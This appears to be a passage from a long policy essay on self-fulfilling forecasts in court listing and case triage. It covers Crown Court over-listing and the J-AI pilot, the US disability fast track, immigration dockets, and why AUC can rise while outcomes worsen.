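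Petkun's comparison deals with this better because it sorts motions by when lawyers filed them, not when judges decided them. Petkun still found that appeals courts more often reversed the matters that were more exposed to the deadline. The comparison could mislead if lawyers with particular kinds of cases timed their motions around the list, but the timing would have to be quite precise. This is the best evidence in any of these studies that a deadline changed what judges decided as well as when they decided it.

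Chemin and colleagues found no increase in appeals in the Kenyan experiment, but the recorded appeal rate in the control courts was zero, so the measure could detect only a large change. They also found no significant rise in cases that judges dismissed or otherwise closed early.

RAND asked lawyers whether their case had been managed fairly, and between 85% and 90% said yes whichever approach the judge had taken. It did not measure errors, and a lawyer can think a timetable fair and still have lost a witness because of it. Referring cases to mediation and similar programmes did change results. Referred cases took about as long and cost about as much as others, but they were more likely to end with someone paying money. Fewer claimants dropped their cases without being paid, and judges decided fewer cases on motions.

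In Rome, by contrast, the appeal rate fell when judges scheduled hearings closer together. Those judges saved time because they didn't have to relearn their cases. An American judge with many motions pending on 30 March can save time only by spending less of it on each motion.

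## What happens when a list is overbooked on a forecast of who will drop out?

More than half of the trials that the Crown Court lists do not start on their listed day. Of the 7,006 trials with a start date in the last three months of 2025, 42% went ahead, 32% cracked (a trial was no longer needed) and 26% were ineffective (the trial needed a new date), according to the Ministry of Justice's *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2026). Before the pandemic, about half went ahead. In the latest figures, from the Ministry of Justice's *Access to justice* (2026), 31% of trials cracked and 25% were ineffective between April and June 2026, and the court had 80,829 open cases at the end of June.

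Courts over-list so that a judge has another trial to hear when the first one collapses. If too few collapse, the court has to send people home. Over-listing was the most common reason for ineffective trials at the end of 2025. It accounted for 26% of them, or about 470 trials in three months, compared with 11% for absent defendants and 10% for prosecutors who were not ready. If all 470 were otherwise ready, courts turned away roughly one in seven of the trials that could have started.

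Courts also cancel trials before the day, which the ministry calls vacating them. They vacated 5,788 trials in the same three months. A third of these ended in a guilty plea, and prosecutors dropped another 19%. Courts vacated 14%, or about 810 trials, because they expected to run out of time. That is more than the number of trials that lost their dates on the day because of over-listing. Vacated trials passed 6,000 for the first time in the following quarter, according to Solicitor News' *Court delays persist despite rise in crown court disposals, new statistics reveal*.

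### Ten trials for six places

Suppose a court can hear six trials a week and each listed trial has a 40% chance of dropping out. If the court lists ten, an average of six will be ready, which seems to match its capacity exactly.

The number of ready trials varies from week to week, though. If trials drop out independently of each other, the chance that exactly seven of the ten are ready is 21.5%. The chance of eight is 12.1%, of nine 4.0% and of ten 0.6%. The court therefore turns away at least one ready trial in about 38% of weeks. Averaged over all weeks, it turns away 1 × 0.215 + 2 × 0.121 + 3 × 0.040 + 4 × 0.006, or 0.6 trials a week. It also leaves an average of 0.6 places a week empty, because in some weeks too few trials are ready.

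| Trials listed | Average heard | Average turned away | Weeks with at least one turned away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.6 | 0 | 0% |
| 8 | 4.7 | 0.1 | 11% |
| 10 | 5.4 | 0.6 | 38% |
| 12 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 67% |

Over-listing helps at first. A court that lists ten trials hears 50% more than one that lists six, but each extra trial helps less than the one before. An eleventh would add 0.22 to the average number heard and 0.38 to the average number turned away. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad it is to leave a courtroom empty compared with sending a witness home, which cannot be worked out from a forecast of drop-outs.

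The 40% figure is plausible. At the end of 2025, about half of listed Crown Court trials fell through for reasons other than over-listing. The assumption that trials fall through independently of each other is less plausible, because a shortage of barristers or a late prison van can stop several at once. In 2022, the year of the barristers' strike, 36% of trials were ineffective, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies.

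Suppose each trial's chance of dropping out is 20% in half of all weeks and 60% in the other half. A forecast of 40% is still correct on average over the year. But a court that lists ten trials every week now turns away an average of 1.05 ready trials a week, compared with 0.6 when the chance is 40% every week. It turns away nearly all of them in the weeks when the chance of dropping out is 20%.

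### How over-listing could feed itself

A trial that the court turns away gets a new date, perhaps months later. A witness may give up in the meantime, causing the trial to collapse. Software refitted to the court's records would then predict more collapses, so the court would list more trials to compensate and turn away still more that are ready. Some steps in this loop have much stronger evidence than others.

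| Step | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Courts list more trials than they can hear | Shown | The listing rules allow it, and official figures count the results |
| Courts turn away trials because of over-listing | Shown | About 470 Crown Court trials in three months |
| Witnesses give up during long waits | Reported | Accounts from judges and lawyers |
| Turning a trial away makes it more likely to collapse later | Conjectured | No published measurement is known |
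| Software learns from the collapses and the court over-lists more | Conjectured | No court is known to have done this |

The official figures are consistent with witnesses dropping out because of delay. The median wait for defendants who pleaded not guilty and had a jury trial was 48.9 weeks at the end of 2025, up from 27.1 weeks at the end of 2019. Over roughly the same period, the share of defendants whose case was dropped rose from 10% to 18%. However, prosecutors drop cases for many reasons, and the figures do not distinguish cases whose trials a court had already turned away from other cases.

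Even if the conjectures are right, the effect through witnesses may be small. Suppose that turning a trial away raises its chance of dropping out next time from 40% to 60%. In the court that lists ten trials, only 0.6 on average would be returning after being turned away, so the average chance of dropping out would rise to just 41.2% and the court would still list ten.

Over-listing may also prevent the loss of some witnesses, because it shortens the wait for trial. If the court listed only six trials a week, it would hear an average of 3.6, and other cases would wait much longer. The risk of losing witnesses to delay is therefore a reason both for and against over-listing.

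A mistake in the data could do more damage. Suppose engineers fit the software to a record of whether each trial went ahead, without the reasons why some didn't. In the court that lists ten, 5.4 trials go ahead on average, so the software estimates a dropout rate of 46%, although the true rate is 40%. To get six ready trials at the estimated rate, the court lists 11. On average 5.6 of those go ahead, so the forecast dropout rate rises to 49%, and the court lists 12.

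If the court rounds to the nearest whole trial, it stays at 12 and turns away 1.4 ready trials a week, more than twice as many as before, even though no witness has given up. The software is counting the effects of the court's own over-listing as unreliability among the parties.

Engineers can avoid this by counting only trials that were not ready, and the Crown Court's records distinguish over-listing from other reasons. The records may not always separate the two correctly, though. According to a Ministry of Justice factsheet, 1,123 of the 7,606 ineffective trials in 2024 were ineffective because an advocate could not attend. The ministry mentions advocates who are still in another trial that has overrun. If the overrunning trial started late because its own court was over-listed, the record for the ineffective trial would show an absent advocate, and software would count that trial as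 a genuine drop-out.

Courts schedule fewer trials per day than they did in 2016 but cancel more at the last minute, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank. National trends therefore do not look like a simple spiral of ever longer lists. Criminal justice blogger Russell Webster, summarising the think tank's findings, writes that over-listing causes a growing share of the cancellations. The average trial has become 12% longer since 2016, so each courtroom can hear fewer trials, and a list can be too long even though it is shorter than it used to be. The IFS found that the rise in ineffective trials had only a modest effect on the backlog. If over-listing does lead to more over-listing, it probably harms the people sent home more than the size of the backlog suggests.

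### The listing tool in Preston and Isleworth

The government began testing an AI listing tool at Preston and Isleworth Crown Courts in early 2026. The New Law Journal calls the tool J-AI and reports that the government intends to roll it out nationally "as soon as possible" if the pilot succeeds. The ministerial statement published by UK Parliament describes the tool as part of a move from local pen-and-paper listing to a national system based on data.

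J-AI's stated purpose is to help listing officers judge how long cases will take, and nobody has said that it over-lists trials. But in a speech reported by the Law Gazette, the Lady Chief Justice suggested that new tools could also flag trials that might be ineffective and, in the longer term, identify cases that should have priority. A court that over-lists trials would do so based on the first kind of forecast.

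The model comes from the National Health Service. Courts minister Sarah Sackman, who has tried the tool, said it uses technology and thinking that have become common there. Ministers do not appear to have said publicly which NHS system they mean. Hospitals and courts both have to schedule work of uncertain length in expensive rooms. But a defendant may gain a great deal if a trial does not go ahead, while patients seldom benefit from a cancelled operation, so a model borrowed from hospitals would need to allow for people who want the forecast event to happen.

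Little else is public about the tool's inputs, and no results from the pilots appear to have been published. The number of times a trial has already failed to go ahead would be a natural input, but it could create a feedback loop. If that count included occasions when the court ran out of time, the software would rate a trial as unreliable because the court had turned it away. A listing officer who trusted the rating might then put the trial behind another one, and the court might turn it away again.

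In March, Sackman (2026), in *HM Courts and Tribunals Service*, a written answer to a parliamentary question, gave four criteria for judging the pilot:

- less administrative effort in listing
- more timely and consistent listing activity
- the effect on listing accuracy and the rework that errors cause
- the effect on how well courts use their capacity

The courts service will also ask judges and staff whether the tool is usable and whether they trust it. The findings will inform any decision to use the tool more widely. If the work goes ahead, the government will design an evaluation to its own social research standards and expects to publish it.

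These are sensible tests of an office tool, but some of them could reward harmful feedback. In the example court, going from 10 listed trials to 12 raises the use of capacity from 90% to 96% but more than doubles the number of ready trials turned away. The rework criterion might reflect this if the evaluators count the effort of finding new dates for those trials, but it would not if they count only corrections to the list.

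Accuracy has a similar weakness. If the tool forecasts a two-day trial and the judge keeps the trial to two days because another is waiting, the evaluators will record a correct forecast. Consistency can also improve while every court makes the same mistake. "Timeliness of listing activity" seems to mean how promptly staff prepare lists, not how soon trials take place.

None of the four criteria covers whether witnesses come back after a wasted day, whether defendants change when they plead guilty, or whether trials in tight slots end differently. A short pilot could miss these later effects even if the evaluators looked for them, because a trial turned away in the spring may not return until the pilot is over. The evaluators would learn more by comparing lists made with the tool to randomly chosen lists made without it, and following both sets of cases to the end.

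On 12 October the government responded to all 180 recommendations of Leveson's review, including two, 94 and 95, on using technology, and AI in particular, to improve scheduling. The Ministry of Justice's accompanying press release, *Technology to bolster justice for victims as government responds to Leveson* (2026), says that the government accepted the overwhelming majority of the recommendations, at least in principle. It mentions neither the listing tool nor recommendations 94 and 95. The Judiciary of England and Wales's response in July also omits those two, going from recommendation 92, on a national framework, to 97.

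### Whether the new framework could act as a brake

The National Listing Framework, in force since 1 October, still allows over-listing, in which a court lists several trials for the same place. Under the practice direction from the Judiciary of England and Wales, the court must consider how likely some trials are to drop out, the harm that delay does to the people involved, and the effect on victims, witnesses, defendants and advocates if it does not reach their case. It must also tell the parties clearly what kind of listing they have and try to settle in advance which trial will proceed. The terms "floater" and "backer", which meant different things in different courts, are now forbidden.

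The framework's readiness checks could make over-listing less necessary. A court may list a trial only if it is ready or the court expects it to be ready by the date. Each court centre must also have a system for collecting and reviewing certificates of readiness. The Witness Care Unit joins staff and prosecutors at their review meeting three weeks before the trial week. The unit may already know that a witness is wavering, whereas a model fitted to old cases could only estimate how likely that is.

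Suppose these checks remove enough doubtful trials that each remaining one has only a 15% chance of dropping out. The court can then list seven for its six places. It will hear an average of 5.6 trials a week, slightly more than when it listed ten at 40%, and turn away about 0.3 instead of 0.6. This works only if the court has other ready trials to replace the doubtful ones, and it depends on how many drop-outs anyone can foresee. Staff can chase a missing report three weeks ahead, but they may have no warning of a guilty plea on the morning of the trial.

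The rules also protect trials that a court has already turned away. Staff may not give such a trial a new date themselves. It must go back to a judge, who has to consider giving it higher priority or a Fixed Date. If it had a Flexible Date, which can move within a week, it should get a Fixed Date next time where practicable. This makes the trial less likely to be postponed repeatedly, which would wear out its witnesses most.

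Under the Judiciary of England and Wales's guidance for listing officers, staff should tell the Resident Judge about trials that the court repeatedly fails to reach, or patterns affecting particular kinds of case. If they also record the reasons accurately, as the guidance requires, engineers can distinguish trials that the court turned away from trials that collapsed, and so avoid the data mistake described earlier. The practice direction also allows the Senior Presiding Judge to require parties to supply listing information in a structured form. Software could use this information easily, so the framework may help forecasting tools spread as well as restrain them.

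One weakness is that fewer people bear the remaining risk. Suppose five of the ten trials in the example have Fixed Dates and always go first, and the other five have Flexible Dates. The court still turns away 0.6 trials a week, but all of them now come from the flexible group. On average, three flexible trials are ready each week, so each ready trial has a 20% chance of losing its place. If the court shared the risk equally among all ten, the chance would be 10%.

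This is deliberate, since judges give Fixed Dates to the cases that delay would harm most. But the third priority tier, which normally gets Flexible Dates, consists of cases that need evidence from ordinary members of the public, who can also give up.

The framework could also lower the ineffective rate without getting more trials heard. If staff cancel a trial three weeks ahead because the list is too long, the statistics count it as vacated rather than ineffective, as it would be if they cancelled on the day. Earlier cancellation is better for a witness who would otherwise have taken a day off work, but the trial still loses its date. Both figures are therefore needed to judge whether the framework is working.

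It is too early to tell whether the framework has changed how many trials drop out. The ministry's next statistics, due on 10 December, should cover July to September, before the framework began. Court centres have until April 2027 to submit draft plans for applying it and until July to publish the final versions. The government is also spending up to £5 million on case coordinators for every Crown Court, who are meant to find and fix problems in individual cases earlier. If fewer trials drop out next year, it will be hard to separate the framework's effect from the coordinators'.

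The Judiciary of England and Wales' *National Listing Framework* (2026), an official overview, proposes a broader test of success than the one for the AI pilot. Shorter waits and fewer ineffective hearings matter under this test, but so does whether courts give proper priority to the cases that delay affects most. A listing tool could meet all four of the pilot's criteria without giving those cases proper priority.

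### Clinics that double-book unreliable patients

Clinics began using forecasts to overbook before courts did. A clinic estimates each patient's chance of missing an appointment, then books two patients into the same slot if both seem likely to miss it.

Suppose a clinic has half-hour slots, and one group of patients misses 40% of appointments while another misses 10%. If the clinic books one person from the first group into a slot, the slot has a 60% chance of being used. If it books two, the chance rises to 84%. But each patient who comes then has a 60% chance of finding the other one there and, if so, an even chance of being seen second, so the average wait is nine minutes. Patients from the more reliable group have slots to themselves and, if the clinic runs on time, do not wait.

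The forecasts in this example are perfectly accurate. Even so, somebody who never misses an appointment waits longer because they resemble people who do.

*Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2022) studied a large specialty clinic in the United States where Black patients were more likely than others to miss appointments. When the researchers combined forecasts of non-attendance with software that chose the most efficient schedule, Black patients disproportionately ended up in overbooked slots and waited longer. The software minimised the total cost of patients' waiting, doctors' idle time and doctors' overtime, without taking into account which patients waited.

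The researchers then told the software to reduce the racial gap in waiting times as well, which removed the gap without significantly raising the cost of the schedule. This suggests that a scheduler can keep most of the benefit of forecasting without making the same people wait longer each time, although the study covers only how forecasts affect waiting times.

Samorani and colleagues also suggest that a bad experience in the waiting room may make patients less engaged and more likely to miss later appointments. This would create a feedback loop, but they did not measure it. If it led the first group in the example to miss 50% of appointments instead of 40%, a double-booked slot would have a 75% chance of being used. The clinic might respond by booking three people per slot. Those who came would then wait an average of 15 minutes instead of nine, which would give them another reason to miss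 later appointments.

Clinics are an imperfect comparison for courts. A patient in an overbooked slot usually sees a doctor the same day, while a trial that the court does not reach may wait months. A trial also needs many people to attend at once, so one person's absence can waste everybody else's day. Both differences suggest that overbooking does more harm to the people it delays in court than in a clinic, but they do not establish that the delay makes people less likely to return.

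Software that ranked trials only by their chance of dropping out would double-book the most fragile ones, such as those that depend on a single frightened witness. These trials are often the ones most harmed by delay. The English framework would give many of them a Fixed Date for that reason, so a listing officer using the software would sometimes be advised to double-book a trial that should have a Fixed Date under the rules.

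## Does sorting cases into fast and slow tracks change who wins?

People who claim disability benefits in the United States may get a decision in two weeks or wait several months, depending partly on a forecast of the result. The Social Security Administration (SSA), which runs the two federal disability programmes, has used this forecast nationally since February 2008, according to its *Quick Disability Determinations (QDD)*. While a court that schedules more cases than it can hear uses forecasts to decide which cases may lose their dates, the SSA uses its forecast to decide who examines a claim and how soon. If the choice of examiner or the timing also affects the decision, the forecast could help bring about the result it predicts.

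### How a claim gets onto the fast track

A local SSA office takes the application, checks non-medical conditions such as income, and sends the electronic file to a state agency, which decides whether the claimant is disabled. As the office sends the file, software gives it a score between 0.0001 and 0.9999. A high score means the claimant is probably disabled and the medical evidence should be quick to obtain. If the score reaches a threshold, the software flags the claim as a Quick Disability Determination.

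The software scores only what staff typed in at the application stage, so two people with the same illness could get different scores because one of them described it better. The Social Security Administration's *Processing Quick Disability Determinations (QDD) Cases* (2024) tells staff to record conditions in the claimant's own words and to be careful with abbreviations, because the model depends on complete information.

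Staff cannot add the flag themselves. When the Social Security Administration extended the system nationwide, someone suggested letting experienced examiners refer claims that the software had missed. The agency refused because it expected the model to identify the right claims, according to its *Amendments to the Quick Disability Determination Process* (2007).

Within one working day, a flagged claim goes to an examiner experienced in priority cases, while other claims may wait until an examiner is free. The legal test for disability is the same for both. *Quick Disability Determination Cases* (Koudou and Dely, 2022) reports that the software flagged between 6.3% and 7.4% of cases a year from 2015 to 2020. The median flagged case took 13 or 14 days, and the median for other cases was 83 to 100 days. The delay from missing the fast track has probably grown since then, because average processing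 time rose from 121 days in fiscal year 2019 to 219 in 2023, according to NOSSCR's *SSA's OIG Releases Report on Staffing, Productivity, and Processing Times* (2025).

### What an allowance rate of 93% can show

Soon after the system went national, the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *National Rollout of Quick Disability Determinations* (2009) examined a sample of 575 from the 40,432 claims that the software had flagged between March and September 2008. State agencies had allowed 537 of them, or 93%. The auditors thought the software had been right to select the other 38 too, given what the claimants first told the agency, and concluded that the system was working as intended.

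A good forecast would produce a rate like this, but so could a forecast that influenced the examiners. Suppose that 80 of 100 flagged claims are so strong that any examiner would allow them. Examiners would allow five of the 20 doubtful claims without seeing the flag, and 13 after seeing it. The allowance rate is then 85% without the flag and 93% with it. The software appears to have been right about 93 claims, although eight of them succeeded only because of the flag.

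Examiners can see the flag in a bar at the top of the electronic file, according to the Social Security Administration's *Adding and Modifying Compassionate Allowances (CAL) Status* (2024), and they know it means the claimant is very likely to be disabled. An examiner who is unsure about a claim might reasonably treat the flag as a reason to allow it. The absence of a flag should matter much less, because about 93% of files don't have one.

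The procedure also makes it easier to allow a flagged claim than to refuse it. Under the Social Security Administration's *Quick Disability Determinations* (2007), a claim leaves the quick process if the examiner cannot decide it fully in the claimant's favour, and the state agency handles it in the ordinary way. In the 2009 sample, allowances took an average of 15 days and all claims averaged 18, which implies that refusals took about two months. Doubtful claims would take longer under any system, but an examiner who wants to meet the SSA's 20-day goal is more likely to do so by allowing the claim.

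State examiners normally decide claims jointly with a medical or psychological consultant. For several years from November 2010, an examiner could allow most flagged adult claims alone, but in most states still needed a consultant to refuse one. A former consultant objected that the rule was "unbalanced", according to the Federal Register (2010). The SSA replied that it wanted to pay people who qualified as quickly as possible, and that agencies already allowed the great majority of flagged claims.

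The allowance rate had therefore become part, though not all, of the argument for making allowances easier. Accuracy had been at least as good in states where examiners already made decisions alone, and the law requires the Social Security Administration (SSA) to review at least half of all state allowances, which limits how far standards can fall. The rule was due to lapse on 28 December 2018, according to the SSA.

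Anyone who counts flagged cases after the decisions could find an even higher success rate. The Social Security Administration's *Making the Determination in Compassionate Allowances (CAL) or Quick Disability Determinations (QDD)* (2018) tells examiners to remove the flag if they refuse every claim in a case. If the software flags 1,000 cases and examiners refuse every claim in 70, the 930 still flagged will all have succeeded at least in part. The 2009 auditors avoided this problem because their sample included refusals.

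Retraining could make the flags self-reinforcing. The SSA says it keeps refining the model to reflect recent applicants, but does not appear to have said publicly whether it trains the model on decisions about claims already flagged. If it does, the eight claims in the example that succeeded because of the flag would count as evidence for flagging similar claims.

### Claims that hardly need a forecast

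The strongest reason to trust the model is that the claimants it flags are very ill. Among the 537 people whose claims succeeded in the 2009 sample, 85 had lung cancer, 43 had chronic kidney failure and 21 had pancreatic cancer. Another 74 were babies who weighed less than 1.2 kilograms at birth. An examiner with the medical records would allow most of these claims without a flag. Forty-six of the claimants died before their payments could start.

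The death rates that Koudou and Dely report are even better evidence that the model is good at finding people who are gravely ill, because they do not depend on an examiner's opinion, which a flag might sway. Among adults who applied in 2015 and whose claims succeeded, 32.1% of those with a flag died within a year of applying, compared with 4.5% of those without one.

It is less clear how well the software does near the threshold. About two-thirds of the flagged adults were still alive after a year. Most of them presumably had serious conditions too, but the death rates cannot show whether every one of their claims was strong. The group near the threshold may also have changed, since the software flagged 2.9% of claims in mid-2008 and 7.4% of cases in 2019. In 2007, the SSA expected that selecting more claims would bring in some with weaker signs of disability. It has improved the model since,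 so quality may not have fallen, but the 93% figure applies to a much more selective system than the one in use now.

Koudou and Dely give no newer allowance rate. The Social Security Administration's *Fast Track Process Public Use Files* give the number and share of fast-track cases in each state up to the 2024 fiscal year, but not how they ended.

The model may also account for less of the speed difference than the two medians suggest. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue that a forecasting system should be compared with what an organisation would do without it, which is usually to set priorities by hand using fixed categories. SSA staff already do some of this. Of the 575 claims in the 2009 sample, 175 also had a terminal illness marker, which staff can add and which requires quick handling. Many of those claimants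 would have had a fast decision without the model.

### The same score with and without a flag

The SSA originally set a different score threshold for each state office, partly to give the offices roughly equal fast-track workloads. Of two people with identical scores, one could therefore be flagged and the other not because they lived in different places. This unintentionally created nearly the right conditions for testing whether the flag changes decisions.

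The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Selection Process for Quick Disability Determinations* (2012) measured how often this happened. In May 2010, the software flagged 8,946 of 245,382 cases. It did not flag another 3,692 cases that scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring flagged case. The inspector general saw this as a fairness problem, and the SSA replaced the local thresholds with national ones by December 2011.

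If the flag has no effect on decisions, claims with the same score should succeed equally often with and without it. The inspector general compared scores and processing times, but not allowance rates. That month had enough claims to distinguish a gap of about two percentage points from chance. Some offices are probably more generous than others, but researchers could estimate that difference from lower-scoring claims, which none of the offices flagged.

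A gap would reflect everything that comes with the flag, including an experienced examiner and an early start on collecting evidence. To isolate the effect of the flag itself, the SSA could send some unflagged claims to the same examiners, just as quickly, without telling them which claims the software had flagged. Nobody seriously ill would have to wait longer.

Even then, a higher allowance rate would not necessarily mean that the flag caused mistakes, because the flag might prevent examiners from wrongly refusing people whose records are incomplete. The records from 2010 could show whether the flag changed decisions. To find out whether it improved them, the SSA would need other examiners to decide the same claims again from the full medical evidence, without seeing the flag or the first decision.

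### Patent examiners with less time

Research on patents provides more direct evidence that the time allowed for a decision can change the decision. The US patent office gives examiners less time per application as they are promoted, and the most senior get about half as long as some junior colleagues. Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through a series of promotions. As their time fell, the examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the extra patents were of below-average quality.

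The study compared examiners with their own earlier records, so the result cannot simply mean that the office promotes lenient people. The experience examiners gain over a career would not easily explain the result either. It might make them quicker to recognise a good application, but the extra patents were worse.

Less time led to more patent approvals because an American applicant is entitled to a patent unless the examiner finds a reason to refuse, and finding one takes work. A disability claimant has to prove the claim, so a disability examiner with no time to chase a missing hospital record would probably refuse it. Less time could therefore lead to fewer approvals. Time pressure favours whichever decision takes less work. On the SSA's fast track, that is usually an allowance, but in a short court hearing it may be a ruling against the side that still has a witness to call.

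### Fast dockets in immigration courts

Speed can also affect what the parties can do. People facing deportation from the United States may have a lawyer, but the government does not normally pay for one, so they need time to find one who is affordable or free. In May 2021, the government created a Dedicated Docket in ten cities for families who had recently crossed the southern border. Judges were generally supposed to decide these cases within 300 days of the first hearing.

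The Center for Immigration Law and Policy at the University of California, Los Angeles (2022), studied the Los Angeles court's dedicated docket in *The Biden Administration's Dedicated Docket*. About 70% of people on the docket had no lawyer. Judges ordered removal in 99% of the finished cases, usually because the family had not come to court.

The 99% figure greatly exaggerates how often families would eventually lose. A judge can order someone's removal on the day they miss a hearing, whereas a contested asylum claim takes months. Suppose 100 families start together, and 20 miss the first hearing and lose at once. The other 80 take ten months, and half of them win. After three months, every finished case has ended in removal. Once all the cases are finished, 60% have. The Los Angeles study covered less than the docket's first year, so the quickest defeats strongly influenced its result.

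The families are also hard to compare with people on the ordinary docket because the government chose them based on when and how they had entered the country, not at random. Recent arrivals may have had fewer relatives nearby, less money and less stable addresses than other people in immigration court. These differences would make it harder to find a lawyer or receive a hearing notice, even on a slow docket.

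Ingrid Eagly and Steven Shafer's *Measuring In Absentia Removal in Immigration Court* (2020) avoided the bias towards quick defeats by including pending cases. It found that 83% of people who were not in detention had attended all their hearings since 2008. Among those with lawyers, the figure was 96%. Lawyers keep track of dates and explain what will happen, so they probably improve attendance. But people with strong claims also have more reason to attend and may find it easier to get a lawyer, so the gap between the two figures does not measure a lawyer's effect.

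Fast dockets therefore plausibly make some people lose by giving them less time to find a lawyer, but these studies do not establish how often. They also do not test forecasting directly, because a rule assigned the cases and no model predicted how they would end. If engineers later fitted software to the docket's records, it would predict that recently arrived families usually lose quickly. A court might then use that forecast to justify putting more of them on a fast docket.

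### Software that sorts court cases

Much less evidence exists about courts that use software to choose a case's track. Under differentiated case management, American courts assigned tracks by human judgement. Chinese courts have a policy of moving simple cases into a quicker procedure, but no published study appears to have tested whether a forecast of complexity changes who wins in those courts.

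*A Comprehensive Framework for Efficient Court Case Management and Prioritization* (Varma, Warior and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for Indian courts that gives each case a weight based on its age, its seriousness, the laws involved, and whether a lawyer or court official has marked it urgent. Cases with higher weights get earlier hearings, with at most 50 new and 50 older cases scheduled per day. In one example, a murder case with a weight of 0.95 is scheduled for mid-July, and a contract dispute with a weight of 0.45 is scheduled for the end of August.

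The system Varma and colleagues tested forecasts a case's priority rather than its complexity, and no court has used it. They report an F1 score of 99.7% on 10,000 invented cases. Because the cases were invented, the score cannot show how the system would affect real parties, who might prepare differently, miss a hearing or settle because of their date.

The design also includes retraining, in which the system adjusts its weights using the outcome of each case a judge finishes. Varma and colleagues do not specify which outcome. If it were time to completion, cases with early hearings might finish sooner and so seem to have deserved priority. This would be less likely if the outcome were a judge's later view of how urgent the case had been. As a safeguard, the system raises a case's priority after it has waited longer than a set limit.

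### When a label confirms itself

A track label is most likely to come true when attention affects the result. An extra hour of an examiner's time will not change the decision on a claimant with advanced pancreatic cancer, but it might for someone with back pain and incomplete records. Liu and colleagues describe two education projects that suggest how much the attention itself can matter. In a randomised trial at Georgia State University, advising guided by student data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils would drop out found that it had little or no effect on pupils' outcomes.

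For the label to change the result, someone who can affect the result also has to see it and act on it. Liu and colleagues mention a large trial of software that recommended programmes for unemployed people, in which caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations. The SSA tells its local staff not to inform claimants about the flag unless they ask, so few claimants are likely to prepare differently because of it. In a court, the parties usually know their track, and a lawyer on a short one may drop a witness before the judge has read the file.

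Finally, a wrong label does more damage if it is hard to change. Suppose a tribunal puts 100 claims on a short track, and 20 of them need a longer hearing to succeed. If staff notice 15 of these and move them, five people lose because of the label. If nobody can move a claim, all 20 lose, and in the tribunal's records they look like weak claims that belonged on the short track.

The SSA's system makes some of these errors easier to correct than others. An examiner who doubts a flagged claim can return it to ordinary handling. Nobody can add the flag to a claim the software missed, but staff can speed it up by marking a terminal illness. The Social Security Administration's *Compassionate Allowances (CAL) and Quick Disability Determinations (QDD) Fast-Track Processes* (2023) also allows examiners to add a separate priority label for certain listed conditions. A claimant whose serious illness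 is neither terminal nor listed has neither option and so depends most on the model's score.

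## Why can a harmful forecast look accurate?

Accuracy checks compare forecasts with recorded outcomes, so if a strong claim fails because a tribunal put it on a short track, the forecast of failure counts as correct. Most of the theory on when accuracy checks miss such harm comes from medicine, in particular from *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025).

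They examine two common checks, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. Discrimination is how well a model ranks cases, which researchers usually measure by the AUC. The AUC is the chance that the model gave a higher forecast to a random case that had the outcome than to a random case that did not, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

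### Better ranking and fewer finished cases

Suppose a housing court hears 100 disputes about rent and 100 about damp each month, and gives each an hour. It finishes 70 of the rent cases and 50 of the damp cases at the first hearing. Software fitted to these records forecasts that a rent case has a 70% chance of finishing at the first hearing and a damp case has a 50% chance. To save time, the court keeps the full hour only for cases with a forecast of at least 60%, and gives the damp cases half an hour. It now finishes only 30 of the damp cases at the first hearing.

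The share of all cases that finish at the first hearing has fallen from 60% to 50%, but the AUC has risen from 0.60 to 0.70. With only two groups, the AUC is the average of the share of finished cases that came from the group with the higher forecast and the share of unfinished cases that came from the other group. These shares were 70 out of 120 and 50 out of 80 before the change, and both are now 70 out of 100. The AUC rose because the court made the damp cases, which already had the lower forecast, less likely to finish at the first hearing.

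Average squared error does not reveal the harm either. It stays at 0.23 because a forecast of 50% is off by half whether or not the case finishes. The court may still decide that the judge time it saved justified the harm, but it would not learn of the harm from either measure.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of a hospital that wants to reduce radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. It treats only the patients a model predicts will live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who would have benefited no longer get it. When they die sooner, the model separates the two groups even better than before.

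A model that tests well before deployment can still cause harm while looking accurate, because the argument applies however accurate the model was initially. In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful models could raise the AUC by more than 0.1 even when treatment effects were not unusually large.

### When a higher AUC is good news

A second housing court might start with half-hour slots for everyone and finish 50 of its 100 rent cases and 30 of its 100 damp cases. It then gives the rent cases, which have the higher forecast, a full hour, and finishes 70 of them. Its AUC also rises from 0.60 to 0.70, but the share of cases it finishes rises from 40% to 50%. Both courts end with the same schedule, results and AUC, even though the first harmed the parties in damp cases and the second helped those in rent cases.

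The court therefore needs to know what it did before it used the forecast to interpret the change in AUC. Van Amsterdam and colleagues list the possibilities when a resource, such as a longer slot or a reminder, goes only to cases where the outcome is forecast as likely.

| Forecast outcome | Who got the resource before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable, such as finishing at the first hearing | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
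| Desirable | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Undesirable, such as missing court | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Undesirable | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |

The AUC rises when the gap between the two groups' results widens and falls when it narrows. Only one group's treatment has changed, and the earlier policy determines which one. If everyone had full slots before, only the results of the group with the lower forecast can have changed, so a wider gap means that group's results got worse.

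The last row covers reminders for people who are likely to miss court. Suppose that each month, 30 of 100 people in a high-risk group miss their hearing, as do 10 of 100 in a low-risk group. The court starts texting the high-risk group, and the number who miss falls to 20. The AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.60. A manager who watched only the AUC might switch off software that was preventing ten missed hearings a month.

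The table applies only if the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, the court previously treated everyone alike, and the mix of cases stays the same. Courts seldom meet these conditions. Models use many features, listing officers were adjusting slots to the case long before they had software, and a new housing law could change both the cases and their results at the same time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest using the table to look for harm when an organisation has already deployed a model without a proper test, but not as a substitute for that test.

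### What a calibration check can catch

A calibration check would have revealed the first court's problem, because the software forecast that 50% of damp cases would finish and 30% did. But medical researchers check calibration much less often than discrimination.

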